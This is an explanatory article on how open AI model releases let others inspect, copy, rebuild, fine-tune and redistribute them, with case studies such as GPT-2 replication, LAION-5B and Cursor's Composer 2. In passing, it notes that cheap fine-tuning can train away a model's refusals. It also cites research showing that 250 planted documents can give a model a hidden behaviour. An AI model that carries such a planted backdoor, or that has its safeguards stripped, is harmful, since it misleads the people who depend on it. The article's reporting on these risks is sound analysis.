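# Transparent AI systems: how openness lets others copy and reuse them, and what control over misuse remains

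## What can be opened in an AI system, and what each part gives to others

In artificial intelligence, openness means how much of a system its developer releases to other people, and on what terms. The idea comes from software, where publishing a program's source code under an open-source licence lets anyone read it, change it and pass it on. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 96 per cent of the world's code bases use open-source code. The idea fits AI systems badly, because a chatbot's behaviour comes from a long training process rather than from code written line by line. That process produces several separate things, and a company can publish or keep each of them.

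The choice of which parts to open matters outside research because the file that lets a university audit a model also lets anyone else who has it run the model, change it or build a product on it. Other parts of a system are very useful to auditors but give almost no help to someone trying to copy it.

### The parts of a system

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as an architecture, the plan for a very large calculation. The plan specifies how many layers of arithmetic the model has, how wide they are, and how each feeds the next. It also has places for billions of adjustable numbers, which start at arbitrary values. The developer gathers training data, mostly text and program code, and runs the training code, which repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers whenever the prediction is off. The resulting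 numbers are the weights, and they determine what the model produces for any input. The developer then usually fine-tunes the model, training it further in shorter rounds on selected material.

K2-Horizon, a family of six language models, illustrates the amounts of data involved. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, described it in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team trained four of the models on about 22 trillion tokens each (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text). The published training data takes up 21.6 terabytes, and the largest model's finished weights take up 758 gigabytes.

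A trained model takes in a request and returns an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of code. Many recent models first write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page on which the Chinese company presents its largest model, gives an example. A user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its trace and selects the first three for its answer. When the user then asks for the other two, the model can supply them, provided that the user's software has sent the old trace back with the new question. The trace is also text generated by the model, so it gives some evidence of how the answer came about but isn't guaranteed to be an accurate account.

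Most people never handle these parts directly. They use a model through a chat window or, if they write software, through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its outputs. Documentation covers the whole system and includes technical reports, test results, and the model card, a short summary of the model's purpose, limits and scores.

### Inspecting, copying and connecting

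Inspecting a part means learning something about the system from it. Copying a part means getting one's own version, which works without the developer's help. Connecting to a part means making other software work with it while the part stays where it is.

A firm that builds a customer-service tool on Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, sends every request to Anthropic's system. Anthropic can close the firm's account, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports it did with users whose activity could have supported biological weapons work. Shared request formats make it easier to switch a tool from one company's model to another's. Moonshot, for example, accepts requests to Kimi K3 in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

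How much outsiders can check depends on which part of the system is open. Testing a hosted model shows how the service behaved that day, but the company may change the underlying model the next week. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares how one closed and one open-weight model simulate survey respondents, partly because a researcher can keep a fixed copy of open weights and rerun it indefinitely, while hosted versions can change over time.

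| Part | What an inspector can verify | What a copier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | What the model learned from, whether test questions slipped in, whose work or personal details are there | Raw material for another model, but nothing that runs |
| Architecture | The size and structure of the model | A design to train from scratch, with none of the learned ability |
| Training code | How the developer filtered the data and which settings it used | A production line that still needs data and computing power |
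| Weights | The behaviour of one exact version, under any test, and the activity inside it | The trained ability itself, ready to run and to change |
| Outputs | How the model responds to particular requests | Examples from which to train another model (distillation) |
| Reasoning traces | The steps the model wrote down on the way to an answer | Worked solutions as well as answers, for the same purpose |
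| Interface | How the hosted service behaves at the time of the test | A request format that other services can adopt, and no part of the model |
| Documentation | What the developer claims, and whether the claims are precise enough to check | Methods and ideas |

The weights stand out in the right-hand column because, with the architecture and a modest program to run them, they give a copier a finished model with the expensive work already done. An architecture alone is easy to copy and costs its author much less than weights do. The K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Qwen3, an earlier model family, but had to do all the training itself.

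### Why open-weight is not open-source

Press reports and companies often call any model that people can download "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this label is wrong for most leading models, because their developers have released neither the training pipeline nor the datasets. The accurate term is "open-weight", which means that anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer holds back. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

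The usual yardstick for the stronger term is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The Initiative has long kept the list of approved licences for open-source software, and for AI it carries over the same four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. A person can exercise these only with what programmers call the preferred form for making modifications. In ordinary software that is the source code, as opposed to the compiled program that a computer runs. For a machine-learning system the Open Source Initiative lists three things:

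- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code that the developer used to process the data and to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The last item is a compromise. Developers may be unable to republish medical records or licensed books, so the Initiative accepts a full description of the data they cannot share, together with a list of all the data that others can find or buy. It does not make a similar exception for weights released alone. Under its definition, the term "open source weights" is correct only if the data information and code are released too.

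The Model Openness Framework, by White and colleagues at the Linux Foundation and several universities, distinguishes completeness, which is how many of the parts a developer releases, from openness, which is whether the licence on each part lets people use it freely. It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a summary of the data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights during training.

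Under the Linux Foundation framework, a release gets no class if any required component carries a restrictive licence, however much the developer has published. GPT-J, an early community model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, counts as open, while BLOOM, a research model whose licence restricts certain uses, counts only as "source-available". Tse and colleagues describe both this framework and the Initiative's definition as treating openness as a spectrum, but White and colleagues warn against reading their framework that way. It grades how complete a release is, but treats each licence as either open or not.

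A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If its developer publishes the weights, architecture and decent documentation under permissive licences but withholds the training code, the model is an "Open Model" in the Linux Foundation's scheme but doesn't meet the Initiative's definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people still dispute which components an open-source model must include and whether the term allows any restriction on use.

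Open-weight releases disclose much less about training than open-source releases do. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documents behind 41 model releases on 24 yes-or-no questions about how the developer had trained the model, including where the data came from, how the developer processed it, and how much computing power training used. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the highest score among them was 10. The 14 releases classed as open-source or reproducible averaged 16.07, and the lowest score was 14. No open-weight release came with its training code or with data that an outsider could reconstruct. Islam and Zaman note that their method produces part of this gap, since access to code and data both determined a release's group and earned it points.

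Even the better group's disclosures were incomplete. None of the 41 releases met the criterion on overlap between training data and test questions, which readers need to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Reports on later versions of a model can also omit what earlier ones included. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportions of each, but the later reports in the series had no equivalent.

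None of the 16 notable releases in Mozilla's September 2026 survey came with the complete data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). This result is harsher than Islam and Zaman's but need not contradict it, because they chose other models and asked for "substantial" access, while the Initiative asks for a complete description. Few releases meet the strict definition on either count.

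### Three models, from closed to nearly complete

Claude is closed. Anthropic keeps the weights, and customers cannot modify them. Outsiders get outputs, an interface, and documents such as Anthropic's published benchmark scores, some of which Moonshot quotes in its own comparisons. Claude does not qualify for any class in the Linux Foundation's scheme, because even the lowest requires the weights to be released.

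Kimi K3 is open-weight. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, along with a technical report and some infrastructure code. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists the released items, which include tools for running AI agents at scale but not the training data or the full training code. The licence also requires any company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This rules out use for "any purpose without asking", so K3 fails the Initiative's definition on both its missing components and its licence, and it gets no class from the Linux Foundation. CBS News has suggested that Kimi can be both open-weight and open-source, but Moonshot does not claim this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*,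 gave the company credit for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

Very few releases of this size are as open as K2-Horizon. For all six models, the team released the final weights, training logs, pre-training data, 17 code repositories and a total of 380 checkpoints. The models and most of the data are under Apache 2.0, and the rest is under a similarly permissive licence. For the later training stages, the team published pipelines that regenerate the data, rather than the datasets that Class I calls for. The team claims to meet the definition of LLM360, the open-model project to which K2-Horizon belongs, but this definition differs from the Initiative's.

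Any such classification needs a date, because a model's openness can change. When one of the K2-Horizon models first appeared, its model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, offered only the final checkpoint and promised the data, training code and other checkpoints later. During that period, it was only an open-weight model. Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of release decisions, proposes recording four separate milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, weight availability, and the point at which a given kind of user can run it. The last can come much later than the others, since a small hospital may be allowed to download K3's 1.56 terabytes but have no machine that can hold them.

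### The copy problem

These distinctions affect control because of a problem with sharing information in general. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) named it the copy problem, in work on medical records, location data and state secrets. Once one party shares a piece of information with another, "governance over its use is released to the recipient", who then faces no technical barrier to misusing it. The law or public opinion may punish misuse afterwards, but the sender can no longer prevent it. Anyone deciding whether to share therefore has to weigh all the good and bad uses together in advance.

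This leads to a second difficulty, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. People often cannot share one fact without also revealing others. A driver's licence shown at a bar to prove a person's age also reveals their name and address. Model weights are a severe case. Moonshot has no practical way to publish K3's skill at spreadsheets while withholding its skill at finding software flaws, because both are stored in the same 2.8 trillion weights.

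When a developer decides whether to open part of a system, it is deciding how much control to keep as well as how much to disclose. While the weights stay on its own machines, it can refuse requests, ban accounts and replace a faulty version for everybody at once. Once others download the weights, they make those decisions for their own copies, which the developer cannot recall. Moonshot's remaining control over K3 is a legal claim under the licence, which it would have to enforce company by company. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models.

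Trask and colleagues think that the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and doubt that anyone should want to solve it completely, since free copying also has obvious value. But a developer can choose which information to release. Structured access depends on this choice. It lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled channel without receiving the weights, which is possible only because people can inspect a model without copying it.

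Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 has both extremes. One is a long table of test results with several paragraphs of footnotes. On the hardest general-knowledge exam in the table, without tools, K3 scored 43.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3. On one programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. It scored 67.3 with a different harness, so using Moonshot's own made little difference. The footnotes also include some evidence about a competitor's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of 80 tasks on an in-house coding test that included security work. These figures come from the company selling the model, and The Decoder reports that an independent British test found K3's hacking ability far behind that of the leading models. Outsiders need only access to the hosted service to check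 the table, but knowing everything in it would not bring a rival closer to having the model.

The link to the weights is the other extreme. Anyone who downloads them and has the hardware to run them gets every ability in the table and any that nobody has tested yet. The download contains trillions of numbers but no explanation of why they have the values they do. Researchers can probe them, and some research on what goes on inside models is impossible without them. The Decoder raised the possibility that K3 had learned partly from the outputs of a stronger model, but a copy of the weights is not enough to settle this. The file holds the result of the training and no record of what went in, so an inspector also needs the training data. The Allen Institute for AI published the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* describes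 how this lets a user trace a single step of the model's reasoning back to the training text it came from.

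## Rebuilding a system from its published design and data

A developer that keeps its weights private can still help a second team train a similar model from scratch if it publishes enough about how it trained its own. The second team needs an architecture, a recipe for the training data, computing power, and the practical knowledge that papers leave out. The new weights will differ from the original ones because training starts from arbitrary values, but the new model may be able to do much the same tasks, and the original developer cannot switch it off.

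### GPT-2 and two master's students

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The company published a paper about it but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released them in stages, ending with the largest that November. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, trace the idea behind this "staged release" to computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later.

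Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in August, before OpenAI released its version. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to replicate and required specialist knowledge. The students wanted to prove that withholding the weights was futile because a malicious group could also replicate the model. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

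The students started from the code of Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington had built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. Most of Grover's settings worked unchanged, but the data was harder to reproduce. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Its paper gave few details of how it cleaned them, and the students tried and failed to reach its researchers, so they had to guess. They dropped Wikipedia, removed near-duplicates and threw out pages shorter than 128 tokens. A sample of OpenAI's data that came out later showed that they had guessed wrong about length, since it included shorter documents than theirs and none longer than 1,024 tokens.

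Even so, the students' model predicted unseen text about as well as GPT-2 did on most of the datasets they tried. The details missing from OpenAI's paper had done little to prevent copying. The result is weaker evidence about what a lone attacker could have done in 2019, because the students had another team's code, the text encoder from OpenAI's smaller models, and about $50,000 worth of cloud computing provided by Google.

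### What papers leave out

Training methods spread almost as easily as architectures do. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training). Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented during the contest made it 1.6 times faster.

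Large developers also borrow from the contest. Muon, a method for deciding how far to adjust each weight, began there and was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But METR cautions that the public record contains only the ideas that worked, and that a technique that speeds up a tiny model may not help one with more than 100 billion parameters. Knowledge of what failed stays mostly with the people who ran the experiments, and a team copying at a larger size has to use computing power to test which of the published ideas still help.

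A fully open release passes on much more of this knowledge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team released the exact mix of about 6 trillion tokens that it used for the main training stage, the 9-trillion-token pool the mix was drawn from, the code that filtered the text, the training logs, and checkpoints from every stage. A second team has little to guess about the data, and it can also start from a checkpoint partway through training and change only the later stages.

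A team that rebuilds a system from its published recipe also benefits from experiments it did not have to run. The Olmo developers ran each fine-tuning stage several times with different settings, and the training time they report leaves out most of the research that produced the recipe. Most open-weight releases do not share these results, as their low scores in Islam and Zaman's survey showed. Their undisclosed data recipes are still an obstacle to rebuilding them, though anyone can download the models themselves.

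### What training costs

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic that training takes:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of six operations per parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller sets of operations, such as those for comparing distant words in long texts. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only those.

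Take a model of GPT-2's size, with 1.5 billion parameters, and assume that a team trains it on 30 billion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^9) = 2.7 × 10^20 operations

If we also assume that one GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's advertised peak, the run takes 675,000 seconds, or about 190 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would finish it in a day, for about 560 dollars at a rental price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour.

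People now match GPT-2 for even less. The programmer Andrej Karpathy maintains *nanochat* (2025), a small open code base for training a chatbot from start to finish. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says the original GPT-2 cost about 43,000 dollars to train, using 32 of Google's chips for a week. By the end of January 2026, his code could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about 73 dollars. By early March, this took 2.02 hours and cost about 48 dollars. Most of the improvement in those weeks came from switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. Karpathy puts the training at about 4 × 10^19 operations, some 15 per cent of the number in the worked example. It takes fewer operations because better data and methods get the same scores from less training.

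The rule also works fairly well for a much bigger run. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and its main training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. At the speed assumed above, that would take roughly 730,000 GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report durations totaling about 980,000 GPU-hours, a third more, partly because they include restarts after crashes. Including the later stages, the project used 1,024 H100s for 56 days, which would cost 2.75 million dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour.

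Costs rise quickly because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens. A model with ten times Olmo's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times the computation. At the same speed and price, its main training stage would cost about 195 million dollars and take Olmo's cluster nearly eleven years. To finish in five months, a team would need about 27,000 H100s.

### Open datasets and the LAION-5B withdrawal

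People can also reuse a dataset without rebuilding the model it came with. The Brown students released the text they had collected as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, long after the students' copy of GPT-2 was no longer remarkable.

A developer can undo little once others have used its data, as the history of LAION-5B shows. LAION, a non-profit research group, published this dataset as a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, each with a caption. Anyone training on it downloaded the images from the sites that hosted them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, three widely used image generators, all disclosed training on parts of it.

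In December 2023 a research group at Stanford University reported that LAION's dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, cleaning up was hard because nobody hosts the images centrally, so nobody can remove them from every copy. LAION (2024) puts the number of live links in the Stanford report at 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day the report came out and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links, but it could not make them do so.

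Eight months later LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada had supplied digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and LAION used these and Stanford's list to remove 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. Someone who still holds the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that LAION removed. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison does not reveal which ones led to illegal material.

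None of this changed the models developers had already trained. Fortune (2023) reported that other applications still contained an older version of Stable Diffusion. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* describes an older, lightly filtered version that the Stanford group had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It stayed on Hugging Face, a public model repository, until the company Runway removed it in August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. Runway called this a planned retirement of old research models. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted developers to withdraw the remaining "tainted models".

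LAION argues that the case supports open data, because an outsider could find the links only by looking inside the dataset. Thiel told Fortune that a scrape of the whole internet should have been kept to research, if made at all, and needed much stricter checks before release. The timing supports Thiel on the checks, since outsiders found the problem only after companies had built popular products on the data. LAION had filtered the links before release, and now concludes that such filters are not reliable enough without fingerprint lists from child-protection groups.

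### Tracing answers to training text

Ai2's tracing tool is one example of what else outsiders can do with open data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for earlier Olmo models, one of which was trained on 3.2 billion documents. The tool searches the training data for long runs of words that appear verbatim in a model's answer. To make this fast, the developers first sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary, so that a single lookup finds the longest match starting at any given point in the answer. The tool keeps the most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

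In one example, the model solved a math competition problem, and the tool found a line of its calculation, symbol for symbol, in the fine-tuning data. Such a match is useful to anyone judging whether a model worked something out or remembered it. But it does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read it that way. The Decoder therefore overstates what the tool does when it describes it as tracing a step of reasoning to the text it came from.

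The matches can also be useless. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a short biography of himself. It got two of his jobs wrong, and OLMoTrace returned documents that shared stock phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him. Code causes a different problem, because programmers often rename variables when they reuse it, and each new name breaks an exact match. In tests from *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

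Open data is better suited to questions about the dataset as a whole. Researchers can check whether it contains test questions. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments on models with undisclosed data in which rewarding arbitrary answers raised test scores as much as rewarding correct ones, which may mean that the models had already seen the test. Willison also warns of sabotage, citing Anthropic research in which as few as 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden behaviour. Auditors can search open data for such documents, but 250 among billions are hard to find without knowing what they contain.

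### How far a published design goes

A complete published recipe now gives outsiders most of what they need to build a model below the frontier. Anyone with about 50 dollars can train a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. Olmo 3, a much more capable model, costs 2.75 million dollars, which is far more than two students could afford but within reach of many companies and some universities. In Ai2's own tests, a version of Olmo 3 with some extra training scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and 57.5 on a set of hard science questions. Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 70.9 and 67.3.

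Computing power is the main limit at the frontier, so a published design is most useful to organisations that already have the chips. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 could use Muon to train large models, while a small laboratory with the same code could try it only on small ones. Even Ai2 needs outside help with computing. Its *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build infrastructure for open scientific models.

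This barrier gets lower over time. Karpathy estimates that the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold every year. If the cost of training large models fell at the same rate, the hypothetical 195-million-dollar run would cost about 5 million dollars four years later. It may not, since GPT-2 is a small model that many enthusiasts have worked to reproduce cheaply, and some of their techniques won't work for large models. Even if it did, a team that waited for the lower price would have a model four years behind the frontier.

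## Adapting released weights and building them into other products

Downloading finished weights is far cheaper than rebuilding a model from its recipe. To use them, a team needs a machine that can hold the file and, to change the model's behavior, perhaps a few thousand good examples, rather than the 5.5 trillion tokens and 1,024 GPUs used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. The result may pass through several other parties before it reaches a customer, who may never learn whose model the product uses.

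### Running a downloaded model

A typical download contains the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Software called an inference engine loads the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs and runs the model for each request. Many engines also provide an API, so a company's other programs can send requests to the model much as they would to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the text stays on machines the company has chosen.

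Memory is the main obstacle. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes and just fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, so it would need twenty H100s just to hold the weights, and more memory to process text. Firms without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company.

Entrepreneur's opinion article *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* argues that running a fixed copy of a model saves a business from repeating hundreds of internal tests whenever a provider updates its hosted model. Other businesses switch to open-weight models to save money. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, the European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90 per cent after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex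 to Chinese open-weight models.

### Fine-tuning with a small correction

To fine-tune a downloaded model, an insurance company might collect several thousand customer questions with good answers and continue the training on those.

Full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight, takes much more memory than running the model because the training software also stores each weight's latest adjustment and running averages that keep the adjustments steady. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes for the 32-billion-weight model, so the team needs at least seven H100s.

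Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W' = W + BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, a large table of numbers, and W' is the adapted version. B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a table the same size as W. The width of B, which is also the height of A, is called the rank. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the arithmetic is:

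- numbers in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- numbers in B and A together: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072
- share that needs training: 131,072 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.8 per cent

The software usually sets B to zero at first, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. If the team adapts four such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers, it trains 16.8 million numbers in all, as many as a single original matrix contains. Saved at two bytes each, they make a 34-megabyte file called an adapter. A company can keep one copy of the base model and swap adapters for different customers. It can also add BA to W permanently, which lets the adapted model run as fast as the original.

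A rank-16 correction can change a layer's output in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096. Sixteen directions are often enough to teach a house style or a narrow task that draws on abilities the model already has, but they are less suitable for teaching a large body of new material.

LoRA saves less computation than memory, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. Of the six operations per parameter and token in the earlier training rule, it avoids roughly the two that work out adjustments to the original weights. The much bigger saving comes from needing so little text. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and a 32-billion-parameter model, the training takes:

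4 × (32 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^18 operations

At the speed and rental price assumed for the GPT-2 example, this takes less than an hour on one H100 and costs under 3 dollars. Training the Olmo 3 models cost about a million times as much. Real projects cost more than 3 dollars because teams repeat runs, test the results and pay people to write examples, but the price of computing no longer prevents many people from adapting a model. People who want to train away a model's refusals can afford it too.

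### Merging, compressing and passing on

People can also combine models without any training. If two models descend from the same base, a merge can add together the changes each one made:

W_merged = W_0 + a(W_1 − W_0) + b(W_2 − W_0)

W_0 stands for the base weights, W_1 and W_2 for the two fine-tuned versions, and a and b set how much of each change to keep. Merging a model tuned for Japanese with one tuned for mathematics may produce a model that does mathematics in Japanese. The changes can also interfere with each other, and only testing the merged model shows whether they do. Merging requires models with matching architectures and works best when they derive from the same base model.

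Compression lets a model run on less expensive hardware. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 64-gigabyte model to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The rounding introduces small errors, so a compressed copy may answer differently from the original. Kimi K3's published file already averages about 4.5 bits per weight, which leaves little room to shrink it further by quantization.

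Anyone can then upload the new version to Hugging Face, where the page shows a licence, a model card and a tag naming the parent model. These labels are the main public record of where a derivative model came from, and they are often unreliable. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that most models' metadata did not describe their heritage accurately.

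### Families of models on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the largest study of these records, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and used the parent tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 direct children were five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, and only two, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Across the site, quantized copies and adapters were much less likely than fine-tunes to have further descendants. Merges were considerably rarer than the other kinds.

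Parent and child models had different licences in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (14.98 per cent). The changes were mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans some uses, but when a Gemma model's child had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with no such bans. Some models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence had children under MIT, which lets people sell copies.

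Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain their data, since an uploader may pick a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. Not every licence change is a breach. Permissive licences let people put their own terms on a modified version, and a company can relicense its own work. But someone who downloads a "permissive" descendant of a restricted model may be relying on a permission that the uploader had no right to give.

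Documentation also tends to shrink as models are adapted. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with wording that marked them as automatically generated. The parents' own documentation is often poor, as Islam and Zaman's low scores for open-weight releases showed. Someone using a model several generations down may find only boilerplate that describes neither the original training nor the later changes.

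In the 2025 Hugging Face snapshot, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had the most models derived directly from it. Some prominent US companies now use Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase confirming that they run production work on them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. This does not show how many other developers adapt these models.

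### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The launch post did not mention that the company had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Within days, a developer noticed Kimi's name in an internal identifier that Cursor's API returned. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had used Kimi.

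Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they ran.

Cursor then trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, ending with a short round on selected programming tasks. Next, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model attempted these tasks in copies of Cursor's working environment, with the same tools the finished product would have. Cursor updated all the weights instead of using small adapters, and a hosting company, Fireworks AI, ran the model during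 this stage.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported score | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none given | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2's biggest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, so the test closely matches what the company trained the model for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults, Composer 2 barely beats the score reported for the unmodified base model. There is good evidence that Composer 2 is much better at the kind of coding Cursor trained it for, but less evidence that it is better at programming in general.

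Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing power on its own training as Moonshot had on Kimi, a far larger undertaking than a 3-dollar adapter. The figure is rough, because The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, not of all the computing power behind the final model. Even if Cursor did contribute three quarters of the total, it avoided building a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

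Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was authorised under a commercial partnership arranged through Fireworks, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post was a mistake. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built on the same Kimi checkpoint, and that Cursor's own training used 85 per cent of the total computing. The company has also begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and may soon no longer need Moonshot's models.

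### What licences demand and what they can enforce

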